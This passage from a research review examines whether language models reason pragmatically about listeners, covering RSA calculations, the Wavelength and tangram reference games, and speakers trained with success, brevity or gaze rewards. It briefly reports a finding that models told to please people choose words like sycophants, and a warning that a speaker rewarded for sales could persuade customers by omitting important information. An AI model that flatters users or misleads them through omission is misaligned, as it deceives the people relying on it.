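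Lack of depth is therefore an unlikely reason for the mismatches in the Moore's paradox study. Gemma 4 31B, which was in both studies, could usually follow a chain of up to eight levels in the games when a prompt described the opponent, but its family had a false positive rate above 0.5 with reasoning in the Moore's paradox study. The game prompts supplied the payoffs, the possible moves and the behaviour of the level-0 player. Someone interpreting a remark has to realise that they need the equivalents, including what else the speaker could have said, and then supply them. In the experiments by Kou and colleagues, adding one sentence about the speaker's intention made a model interpret "some" pragmatically far more often. Asking a model to predict Robin's words just before it interprets them would test whether it listens more consistently after speaking, as people did in the boot game.

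## Comparing models with calculated pragmatic speakers

Researchers can calculate what the pragmatic speaker $S_1$ would say and compare the model's words with the result, instead of checking the model against itself. They can also add the calculation to the model and see whether its words improve. If the model already predicted its listener well, adding the calculation shouldn't help much.

### Scoring a model's descriptions

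*Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) compared Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with $S_1$ in 2,940 reference games. Each game had seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, colour, type and orientation, and the model had to describe one in as few words as possible.

For every game, they needed a list of things a speaker might say. A program built some descriptions by combining features, and the model supplied others from its own most probable answers. Llama's score for a description was the probability it gave to that string of words. The $S_1$ score was

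$$P_{S_1}(u \mid o) \propto \left(\frac{P_{L_0}(o \mid u)}{|u|}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $o$ is the object and $|u|$ is the length of the description. This is the usual $S_1$ with a cost of $\log |u|$. To work out what $L_0$ would believe, Jian and Siddharth had to decide which objects each description was true of. A simple rule, which rejected any description mentioning a feature the object lacked, was more accurate than asking Llama (99.9% against 97.3%).

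Across all the games combined, the two sets of scores had no clear relationship at any value of $\alpha$. When Jian and Siddharth ranked the descriptions of each object separately, the rank correlation was 0.74 with the rule. They attributed this partly to Llama distinguishing its own phrases from the program's. Among its own phrases, the correlations ranged only from about −0.25 to 0.50, and Llama gave low scores to many descriptions that $S_1$ rated highly. They concluded that they had no clear evidence of a pragmatic speaker.

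The result is also weak evidence against one, because the probability of a phrase depends on how natural it sounds as well as how useful it is, and this version of $S_1$ has no term for naturalness. "A thing facing left" might identify an object perfectly but still be unlikely wording. People might also have departed from $S_1$, but the study had no human participants.

An experiment in *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) reduces the problem of phrasing by giving the speaker a fixed menu of answers. The speaker knows a hidden pair of objects and must pick one option to distinguish it from 99 other pairs. If the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" fits best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the pool. "About the size of a chicken egg" is a slightly worse fit for the pair, but it fits only 231 objects. A speaker who predicts how a literal listener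 will respond has to consider how many other objects each option fits.

All seven language models in Huynh's study reliably changed their choices when the hidden pair changed. Huynh scored each model in three ways, and in eight of the 21 results, the model's position between the best-fitting option and the most distinguishing one was statistically no different from a random chooser's. Sensitivity to what one is describing is therefore not enough to show that a speaker is considering how a listener will interpret the words. Huynh has not yet collected human data, so it is unclear how well people would do.

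### The Wavelength game

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests models on a party game with open-ended clues. The speaker sees two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and a target number between 0 and 100. The speaker then gives a clue of a few words, and the listener guesses the number. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot to cold, one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3.

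The researchers chose 50 pairs of concepts from the commercial game and gave each pair two targets, for a total of 100 problems. They recruited 708 people. For each problem, five participants each wrote a clue and the researchers added a sixth. Fifteen people guessed the target number from each clue, and the researchers kept the clue that produced the smallest error. Another 25 people then guessed from that clue.

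The researchers tested 13 models as listeners. The larger ones were nearly as accurate as people, and the best model in each family usually had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Qwen3 32B, when told to reason step by step, missed the target by 9.85 points on average, compared with 8.98 for people. However, the models' guesses varied much less than people's, and a model tended to give similar guesses even when people disagreed about what a clue meant.

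### Choosing a clue with a simulated listener

As speakers, the models either gave a clue directly or reasoned step by step first. The researchers also added an RSA calculation to each method. They drew 32 candidate clues from the model and used the same model as a listener to estimate how likely each clue was to lead to the target. They then sampled a clue with probability

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) = \frac{P_{S_0}(u \mid s)\,P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} P_{S_0}(u' \mid s)\,P_{L_0}(s \mid u')}$$

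Here $s$ is the target and $u$ is a clue. $P_{S_0}(u \mid s)$ is the probability that the model would give this clue without the calculation, and $P_{L_0}(s \mid u)$ is the probability that the simulated listener would guess the target from it. The sum runs over the candidates. A clue scores well if the model would naturally say it and the simulated listener would understand it. Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein proposed a similar method in 2016. *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (2020) describes their speaker as picking the message with the highest value of $P_{S_0}^{\lambda} P_{L_0}^{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to $P_{S_0}$.

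One problem had a target of 60 on a scale from "short" to "long". Qwen3 32B gave the clue "jeans" when answering directly, "poem" after reasoning step by step, and "novella" with the RSA calculation. The study doesn't report the probabilities behind these choices, so the ones in this table are invented to show how the calculation works with three candidates.

| Clue | Chance the model would say it | Chance the simulated listener guesses 60 | Product | Chance of choosing it |
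|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 24% |
| Poem | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 6% |
| Novella | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 70% |

"Novella" starts as the least likely clue and ends as the most likely, because the simulated listener would rarely guess 60 from the others. Five people who saw the real clues placed "jeans" at 84.4 on average, "poem" at 19.6 and "novella" at 49.0. The calculation had picked the best of the three, though a person's clue, "Hollywood movie", was closer, with an average guess of 59. The calculation could also make a clue worse. For a target of 65 between "art" and "commerce", people placed Qwen's own clue, "advertising", at 64.6. Step-by-step reasoning with RSA replaced it with "branding", which they placed at 74.5.

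### Why the judges disagree

The researchers had three judges guess the target from Qwen3 32B's clues and from the human clues. The table shows how far their guesses were from the target on average, so lower is better.

| Judge | Direct | Direct with RSA | Step by step | Step by step with RSA | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
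| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

RSA helped with every judge, and it helped people more than step-by-step reasoning did. But Qwen did better with the RSA clues than with the human ones, while people did better with the human clues.

The likely reason is that Qwen had also been the simulated listener. If Qwen's estimate of a novella's length was odd, that would have made "novella" more likely to be chosen and then raised its score. With people as judges, adding RSA to the direct method improved results by 3.56 points, about half of the 6.73 points measured with Qwen's guesses. Llama 3 70B did almost equally well with the human clues and the best RSA clues, and it had not been used to choose either set.

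Human clues had a similar advantage when people were the judges. The researchers had picked each one out of six because people guessed well from it, while a simulated listener had selected Qwen's clues. This means 8.98 isn't the error for a typical human clue. It also seems to rest on 40 guesses per problem, compared with five for Qwen's clues. An average of five guesses will usually land further from the target than an average of 40, even if the clues are equally good. The gap between 11.61 and 8.98 therefore probably exaggerates how much better people are at writing clues.

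Simulated listeners may differ from people in other ways. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that researchers had used only simulated listeners to test speaker models that plan around a listener's changing beliefs. Unlike people, these listeners don't account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something.

### What a gain from added RSA implies

The simulated listener was Qwen itself, so the calculation gave the speaker no information that the model lacked. If Qwen had already been choosing clues based on its best predictions of how a listener would respond, the calculation should have made little difference. The gain therefore suggests that Qwen wasn't fully using its ability to predict a listener.

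This doesn't show that Qwen ignored the listener. People's clues also improve when someone tests six of them on listeners and keeps the best, which doesn't mean the people who wrote them weren't thinking about listeners. A direct answer is a first attempt, while choosing among 32 attempts gives a speaker many chances to avoid a bad one. With the best models, 32 candidates consistently worked better than 10. The study didn't test other ways of choosing among the same candidates, such as asking the model which clue was best, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from predicting the listener's guess.

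The gain also doesn't show whether recursion helped. Unger and Buschmeier argue that $S_1$ should be called a "naive speaker" rather than a "pragmatic speaker", because it considers only a listener who takes words literally. In the Wavelength study, though, $L_0$ may not have been literal, because Qwen was prompted to work out where the clue giver intended the clue to fall. We can't tell from the error scores whether Qwen did this by reasoning about the speaker or just placed the word on the scale. If it reasoned about the speaker, then a speaker that predicted Qwen was predicting a listener who reasons about speakers, as $S_2$ does; otherwise, the speaker was closer to $S_1$.

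The same researchers also added RSA when the models acted as listeners, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 32B's average error was 9.85 without RSA and 10.05 with it. One possible explanation is that the models were already reasoning pragmatically. Many of their step-by-step answers considered other clues the speaker could have given.

The researchers think it more likely that the models' guesses were too narrow for the calculation to change much. Suppose a listener hears a clue and gives the numbers 70, 75 and 80 probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, and that the available clues, taken together, point to 75 twice as strongly as to either of the other numbers. RSA then halves the weight of 75, because a speaker who meant 75 had more good clues to choose from. After rescaling, 75 still has a probability of 0.96. If the listener had started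 with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the same step would have given 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, making 75 the least likely number instead of the most likely.

The researchers found that it made little difference whether the alternative clues came from a stronger or a weaker model, which supports this explanation. The other explanation could also be true. Spreading out the model's guesses before applying RSA would help distinguish them. If accuracy then improved, it would mean that narrow guesses had been hiding a benefit from RSA and that the model hadn't already done the reasoning.

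### Proposing alternatives and evaluating them

RSA calculations need a list of things the speaker could have said and judgements about what each would mean. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes a framework called SAGE, in which language models supply both and a fixed program does the reasoning. Models called "proposers" generate the alternatives, and models called "evaluators" judge them. The programs in the paper's three experiments follow accounts other than RSA of how people choose and interpret words, but they need the same two kinds of input.

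In one experiment, a speaker had to single out a coloured shape in a scene from up to eight similar ones. A program had GPT-3.5 propose descriptions and then judge which scenes each was true of. If no description singled out the target, the program prompted it for more detail and tried again. With four or eight distractors, this worked better than asking GPT-3.5 for a description in a single step. But the program often continued when it already had a description that worked, apparently because GPT-3.5 had misjudged which scenes it was true of.

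Another experiment used sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The roundabout wording suggests that the death was unusual, since the speaker could have said "killed". GPT-3.5 alone almost always chose the ordinary interpretation. When the program had it propose simpler descriptions of each event and then ruled out events that had one, it chose the unusual interpretation about 80% of the time, but its accuracy on plain sentences with "killed" fell from nearly perfect to about 80%.

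Evaluators did worse when the judgement was more theoretical. When asked which of Grice's maxims a remark broke, GPT-3.5 selected nearly all of them, while people selected fewer. Yet human raters found its interpretations of such remarks as natural as those the researchers had written. Even when the researchers replaced the maxims with irrelevant statements, such as that the answer was "relevant to building a house", the program did better than asking the model a single question. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from proposing interpretations before choosing one. The extra steps mostly did not improve results with GPT-4o, a stronger model. Current models may also be better evaluators, since most of these experiments used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

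Irony poses a different problem, because the standard $L_1$ gives zero probability to any meaning that is literally false. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, $L_1$ has to conclude that the speaker likes blizzards. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)2*, add a rhetorical strategy, $r$, such as speaking literally or ironically:

$$P_{L_0}(m \mid c, u, r) \propto f_r(c, m, u)\,P(m \mid c)$$

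Here $m$ is a meaning, $c$ is the context and $f_r$ measures how well the meaning fits the words under that strategy. For an ironic speaker, "amazing" fits terrible weather. $S_1$ and $L_1$ are computed as before for each strategy, and the listener then averages over strategies, weighting each by its probability.

The test used Mistral 7B as the listener and Llama 3.1 8B to write 50 alternative remarks for each of 25 ironic and 25 literal stories. A literal listener that relied on Mistral alone gave the right meaning an average probability of 0.73, and the standard RSA step raised this to 0.76. When the listener first chose the more likely strategy, ironic or literal, the average was 0.85 for the literal listener and 0.84 for the pragmatic one. Choosing a strategy first therefore helped, but then considering alternative remarks brought no further improvement. Choosing a strategy raised the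 probability of the right meaning from 0.48 to above 0.8 in the ironic stories, but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.77 in the literal ones, because Mistral classified remarks as ironic too often.

Most of the pragmatic listener's success came from the prior, $P(m \mid c)$. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues made all meanings equally likely beforehand, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.51. They attribute this to the alternatives, many of which were paraphrases of each other. A speaker who can express a meaning in many ways is less likely to choose any one of them, so the calculation spread the listener's belief over several meanings when it should have narrowed it. Huynh also found that an RSA step can make results worse. When added to two simple programs that chose options by similarity, it moved their choices towards random ones rather than towards those of the exact pragmatic speaker. If adding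 RSA doesn't improve a model's results, the cause may therefore be how researchers built the calculation, even if the model wasn't already reasoning this way.

### Fitting a model of polite speech

Researchers can also work backwards from a language model's choices to the goals a speaker would need for RSA to reproduce them. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with a model of polite speech. In a typical story, a friend has baked a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses among eight descriptions, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

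A polite $S_1$ weighs two goals:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \phi) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\phi \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}[V(s)]\big]\Big)$$

The first goal is to inform, as usual. The second is to please, and it depends on $V(s)$, the average number of stars the listener will believe the cake deserves. The closer $\phi$ is to 1, the more the speaker cares about informing. Scontras and colleagues point out that a term like the second encourages white lies.

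Suppose the cake deserves one star, $\alpha$ is 1 and the speaker can say only "terrible" or "not amazing". "Terrible" tells $L_0$ for certain that the cake deserves one star, while "not amazing" leaves one to four stars equally likely. A speaker with a $\phi$ of 0.9 says "terrible" 75% of the time, and one with a $\phi$ of 0.36 says it 39% of the time. Someone who observes how often a speaker says "terrible" can therefore estimate $\phi$.

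Murthy and colleagues fitted a more elaborate speaker, $S_2$, which predicts a listener who is working out both how good the cake was and how much the speaker cares about honesty and kindness:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P_{L_1}(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s \mid u)}[V(s)] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u)$$

The weights $\omega$ represent how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, about pleasing them and about how it comes across. In the last term, $\phi$ is the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants the listener to see in it. This is recursive listener modelling, so a model that actually worked this way would predict what people infer about it from its words.

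The researchers fitted this speaker to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.2 higher than those that didn't. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected directions, and by more than they had moved people's in an earlier study. When told to make someone feel good, the models chose words like a speaker who mainly wants to seem kind, with a low $\phi$, a high weight on how they came across and low weights on informing and pleasing. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a sign of sycophancy, though they haven't tested this on models deliberately trained to flatter.

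They also followed two small open models through training on human or synthetic preferences. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data.

These weights are a useful summary of models' responses, but a good fit doesn't show that a model contains a listener. On choices not used in the fitting, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This shows that they were better than other settings of the same equations, but not that $S_2$ predicts the choices better than $S_1$ would, or better than a simple list of what people usually say about cakes with one star, two stars and so on. Murthy and colleagues caution that the weights of such a complex speaker can be hard to estimate reliably, and that its goals may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

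The equations can also describe a speaker that never simulates a listener. *CRAFT* (2026) cites a proof by Khanh Nguyen that any language model can be written as a "bounded pragmatic speaker", which multiplies how likely a speaker is to say something out of habit by how likely a listener is to understand it, as in the Wavelength formula. The proof uses the model itself for both parts. Since this works for every language model, it can't be evidence that a particular model predicts its listener.

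The polite-speech equations make testable predictions, but so far only about a handful of fixed replies. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that people can be polite in many more ways when they choose their own words. Someone faced with a one-star cake can praise the icing, ask for the recipe or change the subject, and none of these was among the eight fixed replies.

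## Reference games with people and simulated partners

In a reference game, the listener either picks the right object or doesn't, so the experimenter gets a clear result even though speakers can choose any words they like. Replies to a one-star cake are harder to score because nobody can say exactly what the right reply is.

These games test more than question answering does, because the speaker has to consider what else its words fit, as $S_1$ does. A model can answer a question about a picture by naming what it shows, but a true description may not tell a listener which object is meant. "The red fire truck" doesn't help someone who is looking at two red fire trucks.

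If the same players see the same objects again, the game also tests whether they use their common ground. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. A first-time visitor to your office may need the building and floor as well as "the patio" to find your meeting place, but "the patio" is enough the next time.

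### How people shorten their descriptions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, published recordings of ten pairs of students who played such a game in 2001. The players sat in separate rooms. One described ten pictures of baskets or dogs, and the other had to find them among 13. They did this four times with each set.

Baskets are hard to describe because, unlike breeds of dog, most kinds have no common name. In the first round, one pair tried several descriptions of a basket before settling on its rectangular shape. By the fourth round, they needed only a short phrase based on that shape. Across all pairs, the number of words fell by about half between the first round and the second, and every pair matched every picture correctly in every round.

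Psychologists call such a temporary agreement on a name a conceptual pact. Outsiders find these pacts hard to follow. In a 1989 experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, people who could talk to the speaker matched the pictures almost perfectly. People who heard every word but couldn't speak got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round had missed the earlier conversation that made the short phrases work, and they got only 68% to 73% right.

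### Picking out one object in a photograph

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, tested single descriptions, without repetition. The researchers marked one object with a box in each of 1,485 photographs and asked vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to describe it so that another person could pick it out. About two thirds of the photographs contained at least one other object of the same kind. For each marked object, three people also wrote descriptions and two gave them aloud.

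Human judges then saw the photograph without the box and read a description. They could click on the object, say they couldn't find it, or say several objects matched. When a description worked, judges also marked the words that helped. The table shows the results for people and two of the models.

| Speaker | Objects identified (%) | No similar object present (%) | Similar objects present (%) | Unhelpful words (%) |
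|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 92.2 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 9.2 |
| People, writing | 89.3 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 83.3 | 48.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 51.7 | 80.7 | 37.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-34B | 46.5 | 81.1 | 29.4 | 92.9 |
| LLaVA-34B, told to be brief | 36.8 | 80.6 | 15.1 | 56.1 |

GPT-4o did best of the models. It could usually describe an object that was the only one of its kind, so poor object recognition doesn't explain most of its failures. The most common problem was that its description fitted several objects. For a fire truck in a parade, one person wrote "The fire truck farthest from the camera", while one of the models, told to be brief, wrote "Red fire truck".

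When told to be brief, GPT-4o identified fewer objects, and about half the words in its successful descriptions were still unhelpful. It apparently dropped words that listeners needed and kept others that they didn't, which is the opposite of what a speaker who was predicting the listener would have done.

The instructions may partly explain the proportion of unhelpful words, though. Many of the longer descriptions began with phrases like "The object in the red box is", which didn't help judges who couldn't see a box. The sample instruction in the paper doesn't mention that the judges won't see it. A careful speaker might have left the box out anyway, but mentioning it would be reasonable if the listener were looking at the same image.

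Ma and colleagues also created simple pictures in which "left", "smaller", "lighter" and "square" each identified the object on its own. People were more likely to choose a feature the more it stood out, but how much a feature stood out had much less effect on the choices of three LLaVA models. Two descriptions that are equally informative to a literal listener can still differ in how quickly they lead a person to the object. People may therefore have been trying to help the listener find it quickly, or they may simply have named what they noticed first.

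### Models as listeners

A listener in a repeated game must be able to use what the speaker said before. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on ten games that people had already played. The players had described each of 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes, six times. A model read a description and had to identify the figure. Its score was the probability it gave to the right one, so guessing would score 0.083.

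Without earlier descriptions, the models scored only slightly above chance, far below people who were also new to the game. They scored between 0.3 and 0.5 with descriptions from other games, and about 0.8 with the earlier part of the same game. Their scores fell again when the researchers removed earlier descriptions of the figure being described, so the models relied on what the players had previously called that figure.

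The models may have done this without looking at the figures. Each figure kept the same letter throughout the game, and the models saw the correct letter after every earlier description, so a model could find an earlier description with similar wording and copy its letter. Vaduguru and colleagues noticed this shortcut when they built their own listener, and blocked it by showing the images again in a different order. The human newcomers had less information, because they learned only whether each guess was right. Remembering what a phrase referred to last time still uses common ground, but it doesn't require reasoning about why the speaker chose the phrase.

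Wang and colleagues gave seven models a harder version of the task. The models read transcripts of the basket and dog conversations and had to match the pictures, whose numbering changed every round. The three large commercial models averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points a round when they followed a pair from the beginning. No model improved consistently across all conditions.

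Part of the difficulty was following a whole conversation. When GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B saw the discussion of one object at a time, their scores rose by 13 to 17 points in three of four comparisons. Neither telling them the correct answers after each round nor keeping the pictures in the same order helped significantly. But the researchers tested these changes separately, and a model would have needed both changes at once to copy answers from earlier rounds, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

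### When models talk to each other

In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, Zhao and Conwell (2025) had five models play the tangram game in pairs and compared the results with existing human data. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds. Model pairs scored between 10% and 30%, hardly improved and developed no comparable conventions, even though they could see the whole conversation and were told how accurate they were. The models' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, which suggests that much of the problem lay with the listener.

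Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in a later experiment, reported in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Each pair played 50 turns with ten tangrams, swapped roles every turn and learned after each guess which figure was right. This fuller feedback may be one reason for the difference.

Pairs of people started at 81% accuracy and ended at 93%, while their messages shrank from 20 words to 6. Two copies of GPT-5 started at only 56% but reached 99% by the fourth of five blocks. Their messages hardly got shorter, from 58 words to 56. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 did worst, starting at 54% and reaching only about 70% by the last block, with messages of around 30 words.

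Most messages between people described the figures by analogy, such as "the ice skater". Only 5% of the messages between copies of GPT-5 relied on analogy alone, and the rest wholly or partly described the geometry. Jones and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 a new prompt telling it to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in its games with people were then about as short as those between two people, but accuracy was still lower and the players reused fewer of each other's words. Pairs of GPT-5 given the same prompt were both brief and accurate.

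GPT-5 could therefore write short descriptions when told to, and its long ones came from habit or because nothing prompted it to shorten them. It was still worse at settling on descriptions with a person than with a copy of itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that two copies interpret the figures in more similar ways than a person and a model do.

Two copies of a model may also use the same words without adapting to each other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) tests for this by comparing real pairs with artificial ones made by shuffling the partners. People's words overlapped more with those of their real partners than with those of their artificial ones, while the models' words overlapped equally with both.

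Jones and colleagues argue that GPT-5's low accuracy at the start shows that its pairs had to build their conventions during the game. But the improvement could have come from the listener alone, because a listener can learn what a speaker's descriptions refer to even if the speaker would have written the same ones for anybody. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), which used pictures of baskets and kept each player in one role, pairs of models became less accurate over the rounds. Success between models evidently depends on the model or the setup, and models newer than GPT-5 may do better with people.

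### Rewarding success and brevity

Developers can also train a speaker to do what these models did not. To train one, Vaduguru and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, play repeated games with a simulated listener. At each turn the speaker wrote four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed from each one. Both could see the earlier turns.

Let $V$ be the four attempts, $c$ the target, $u(t)$ the description in attempt $t$ and $l(t)$ the listener's guess. The best attempt is the shortest one that worked:

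$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in V,\; l(t)=c} |u(t)|$$

Training then made $u(t^*)$ more probable relative to every description that was longer or had failed.

Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 8, 5 and 2 words, and the listener guesses correctly from all but the shortest. The rule prefers the 5-word description to each of the others. Counting only success would leave the three longer descriptions tied for first, and counting only length would favor the 2-word description, from which the listener guessed wrong.

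The rule does not compare a description with those from earlier rounds, but descriptions can still get shorter during a game because the listener remembers earlier rounds. A phrase that is too short for the first round may be enough by the third, and the rule then favours it.

The researchers tested the trained speaker with people on new images. During a game, its messages about photographs became 41% shorter and listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. A speaker trained only on success was more accurate overall, but its messages about photographs got 7% longer during the game. When the researchers tested a speaker trained only on length, they used a simulated listener, and its accuracy dropped almost to chance.

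Some human speakers in the same study didn't adapt either. They kept writing long descriptions with new wording, and listeners took longer to respond to them. A model that does this therefore behaves like some people, though not like the ones who communicate best.

Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained this way to recommend products might persuade a customer quickly by leaving out important information. In a reference game, the speaker succeeds exactly when the listener does. If the reward depended on a sale instead, the same training would favour the shortest message that led to a sale.

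### Rewarding where a listener looks

A reward based only on the listener's final choice doesn't show which words helped. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) tried to identify those words by predicting where a person would look after each one. They trained a listener model on eye movements recorded while people heard descriptions of objects in photographs, then used it to train a speaker, Molmo-7B.

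One of their rewards gives each word credit for moving the listener's gaze towards the target:

$$r_t = \frac{d(g_{t-1}, b) - d(g_t, b)}{d(g_0, b)}$$

Here $g_t$ is the point the simulated listener looks at after word $t$, $b$ is the box around the target and $d$ is the distance between them. If the gaze starts 200 pixels from the box and one word brings it to 120, that word earns 0.4. If the next word brings the gaze to the box, it earns 0.6. Further words earn nothing while the gaze stays there, and a word that moves it away loses credit.

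The table shows results with human listeners. Some speakers learned from a listener model that pointed at an object and had not been trained on eye movements.

| Training reward | Objects identified (%) | Words | Seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 75.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze moves closer with each word | 75.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze reaches the object at any point | 80.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
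| Ordinary listener points closer with each word | 73.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary listener picks the object at the end | 86.0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Descriptions written by people | 92.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

No single model achieved both the 80.0% success and the 4.0 words mentioned in the paper's abstract. As in Vaduguru and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only success produced the most accurate speaker in the table but also longer messages. The gaze-trained speakers wrote fewer redundant words but more ambiguous descriptions. One of them described a bowl of sauce as just "Bottom-left", where a person had written "bowl on bottom left".

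Most of the shortening seems to come from giving credit word by word. The ordinary listener produced nearly the same result when it guessed after every word, differing by 1.6 points in accuracy and 0.4 words in length. Gaze did affect the kind of description. The speaker in the second row was the only model that mostly used location, as people did.

### A cooperative game based on RSA

In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained both players of a game called Cooperative RSA. The speaker reveals one feature of a target at a time, and the pair tries to identify the target in as few turns as possible. Suppose the candidates include two smooth circles and a rough one. If the speaker says "circle", the listener may rule out the rough circle, because a speaker who meant it would have said "rough". A listener who takes "blue"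 to mean the blue square reasons the same way.

The reward compares the number of turns, $T$, with the minimum that ideally rational players would need, $m$. If the target has $n$ relevant features and the pair takes longer than the minimum, the reward is approximately

$$R = \left(\frac{n-T}{n-m}\right)^2$$

and never less than zero. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a pair that takes two turns earns 1, one that takes three earns 0.25 and one that takes four earns almost nothing. Finishing in one turn earns only 0.25, since that would take a lucky guess.

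The models learned first from 15,000 dialogues that other language models had written by following Bayesian calculations, and then from the reward. The new method, foresight policy optimization (FoPO), adds a term to PPO, a standard training algorithm, so that each player's training takes its partner's learning into account. The term multiplies an estimate of how a change in one player would alter what its partner learns next by an estimate of how much a change in the partner would affect the first player's reward.

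Pairs that included a FoPO-trained model earned more in the game, and the gain was slightly larger when that model was the listener. The researchers also tested the models on seven other games, including an auction and dividing up treasure. After training on Cooperative RSA, Llama 3 8B averaged 59.3 with FoPO and 56.2 with PPO, and Qwen3 14B averaged 62.0 with FoPO and 60.7 with PPO. Without this training, Llama averaged 51.9. The paper gives Qwen's average without training as 51.5, but Qwen's seven separate scores average about 57.7.

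Those seven games test strategic choices and involve little description, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models had become better at choosing words. "Foresight" also refers to the training procedure. The extra term changes how the model's parameters are updated and is not used when the model generates text.

### Fitted to a listener or predicting one

Untrained models may describe things badly partly because of poor vision, especially with tangrams, which few people or models have names for. Vision can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o described lone objects well and did much worse when similar ones were present. Training on human ratings may also contribute. Vaduguru and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models' answers longer, and a model that has learned to give thorough answers will probably give thorough descriptions too. Models also don't get tired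 of writing, so little pushes them to be brief unless a prompt or a reward penalises length. GPT-5's short messages under the new prompt suggest that habit and incentive explain much of the length, but not the difficulty of agreeing on descriptions with people.

The gains from training show that developers can fit a speaker's behaviour to a listener, but not that the speaker predicts a listener when it chooses its words. In the Wavelength game, the added RSA calculation used a simulated listener before choosing each clue. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker had no such listener after training, but the listener's guesses during training had changed which kinds of description it was likely to produce. The speaker may have developed an internal prediction of the listener because that improved its results, or it may have learned to reuse the useful words from its last description and drop the rest.

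These games can't separate the two explanations, because the speaker and listener always saw the same history, so the listener had read every phrase the speaker had used before. Replacing the listener halfway through would change that. A speaker that predicted what its listener would understand would then go back to a fuller description, while one that had only learned to shorten whatever it had already described would keep using "the patio".

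## Fitting words to a particular audience

A speaker who practises audience design will give a first-time visitor fuller directions than "the patio". A language model could do this in several ways. If a prompt says the reader is a new visitor, the model can include the details new visitors usually need. If the visitor mentions having parked behind the library, the model can work out which buildings they have already seen. Or it can predict that this visitor will take "the patio" to mean the library's terrace, and reword the directions before sending them.

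Only the last of these requires the model to predict how a reader will interpret its words. The other two can produce equally helpful directions, so researchers need different experiments to detect each.

### Writing for a labelled audience

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, had ten models explain 2,194 concepts related to mental, physical and social well-being. Each prompt specified the audience as either the "general public" or "domain experts". Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five principles for each audience. Both sets of principles included accuracy. The others for the public were everyday language, brevity, relatable examples and practical advice, while those for experts were technical terms, depth, criticism of the concept and references to research.

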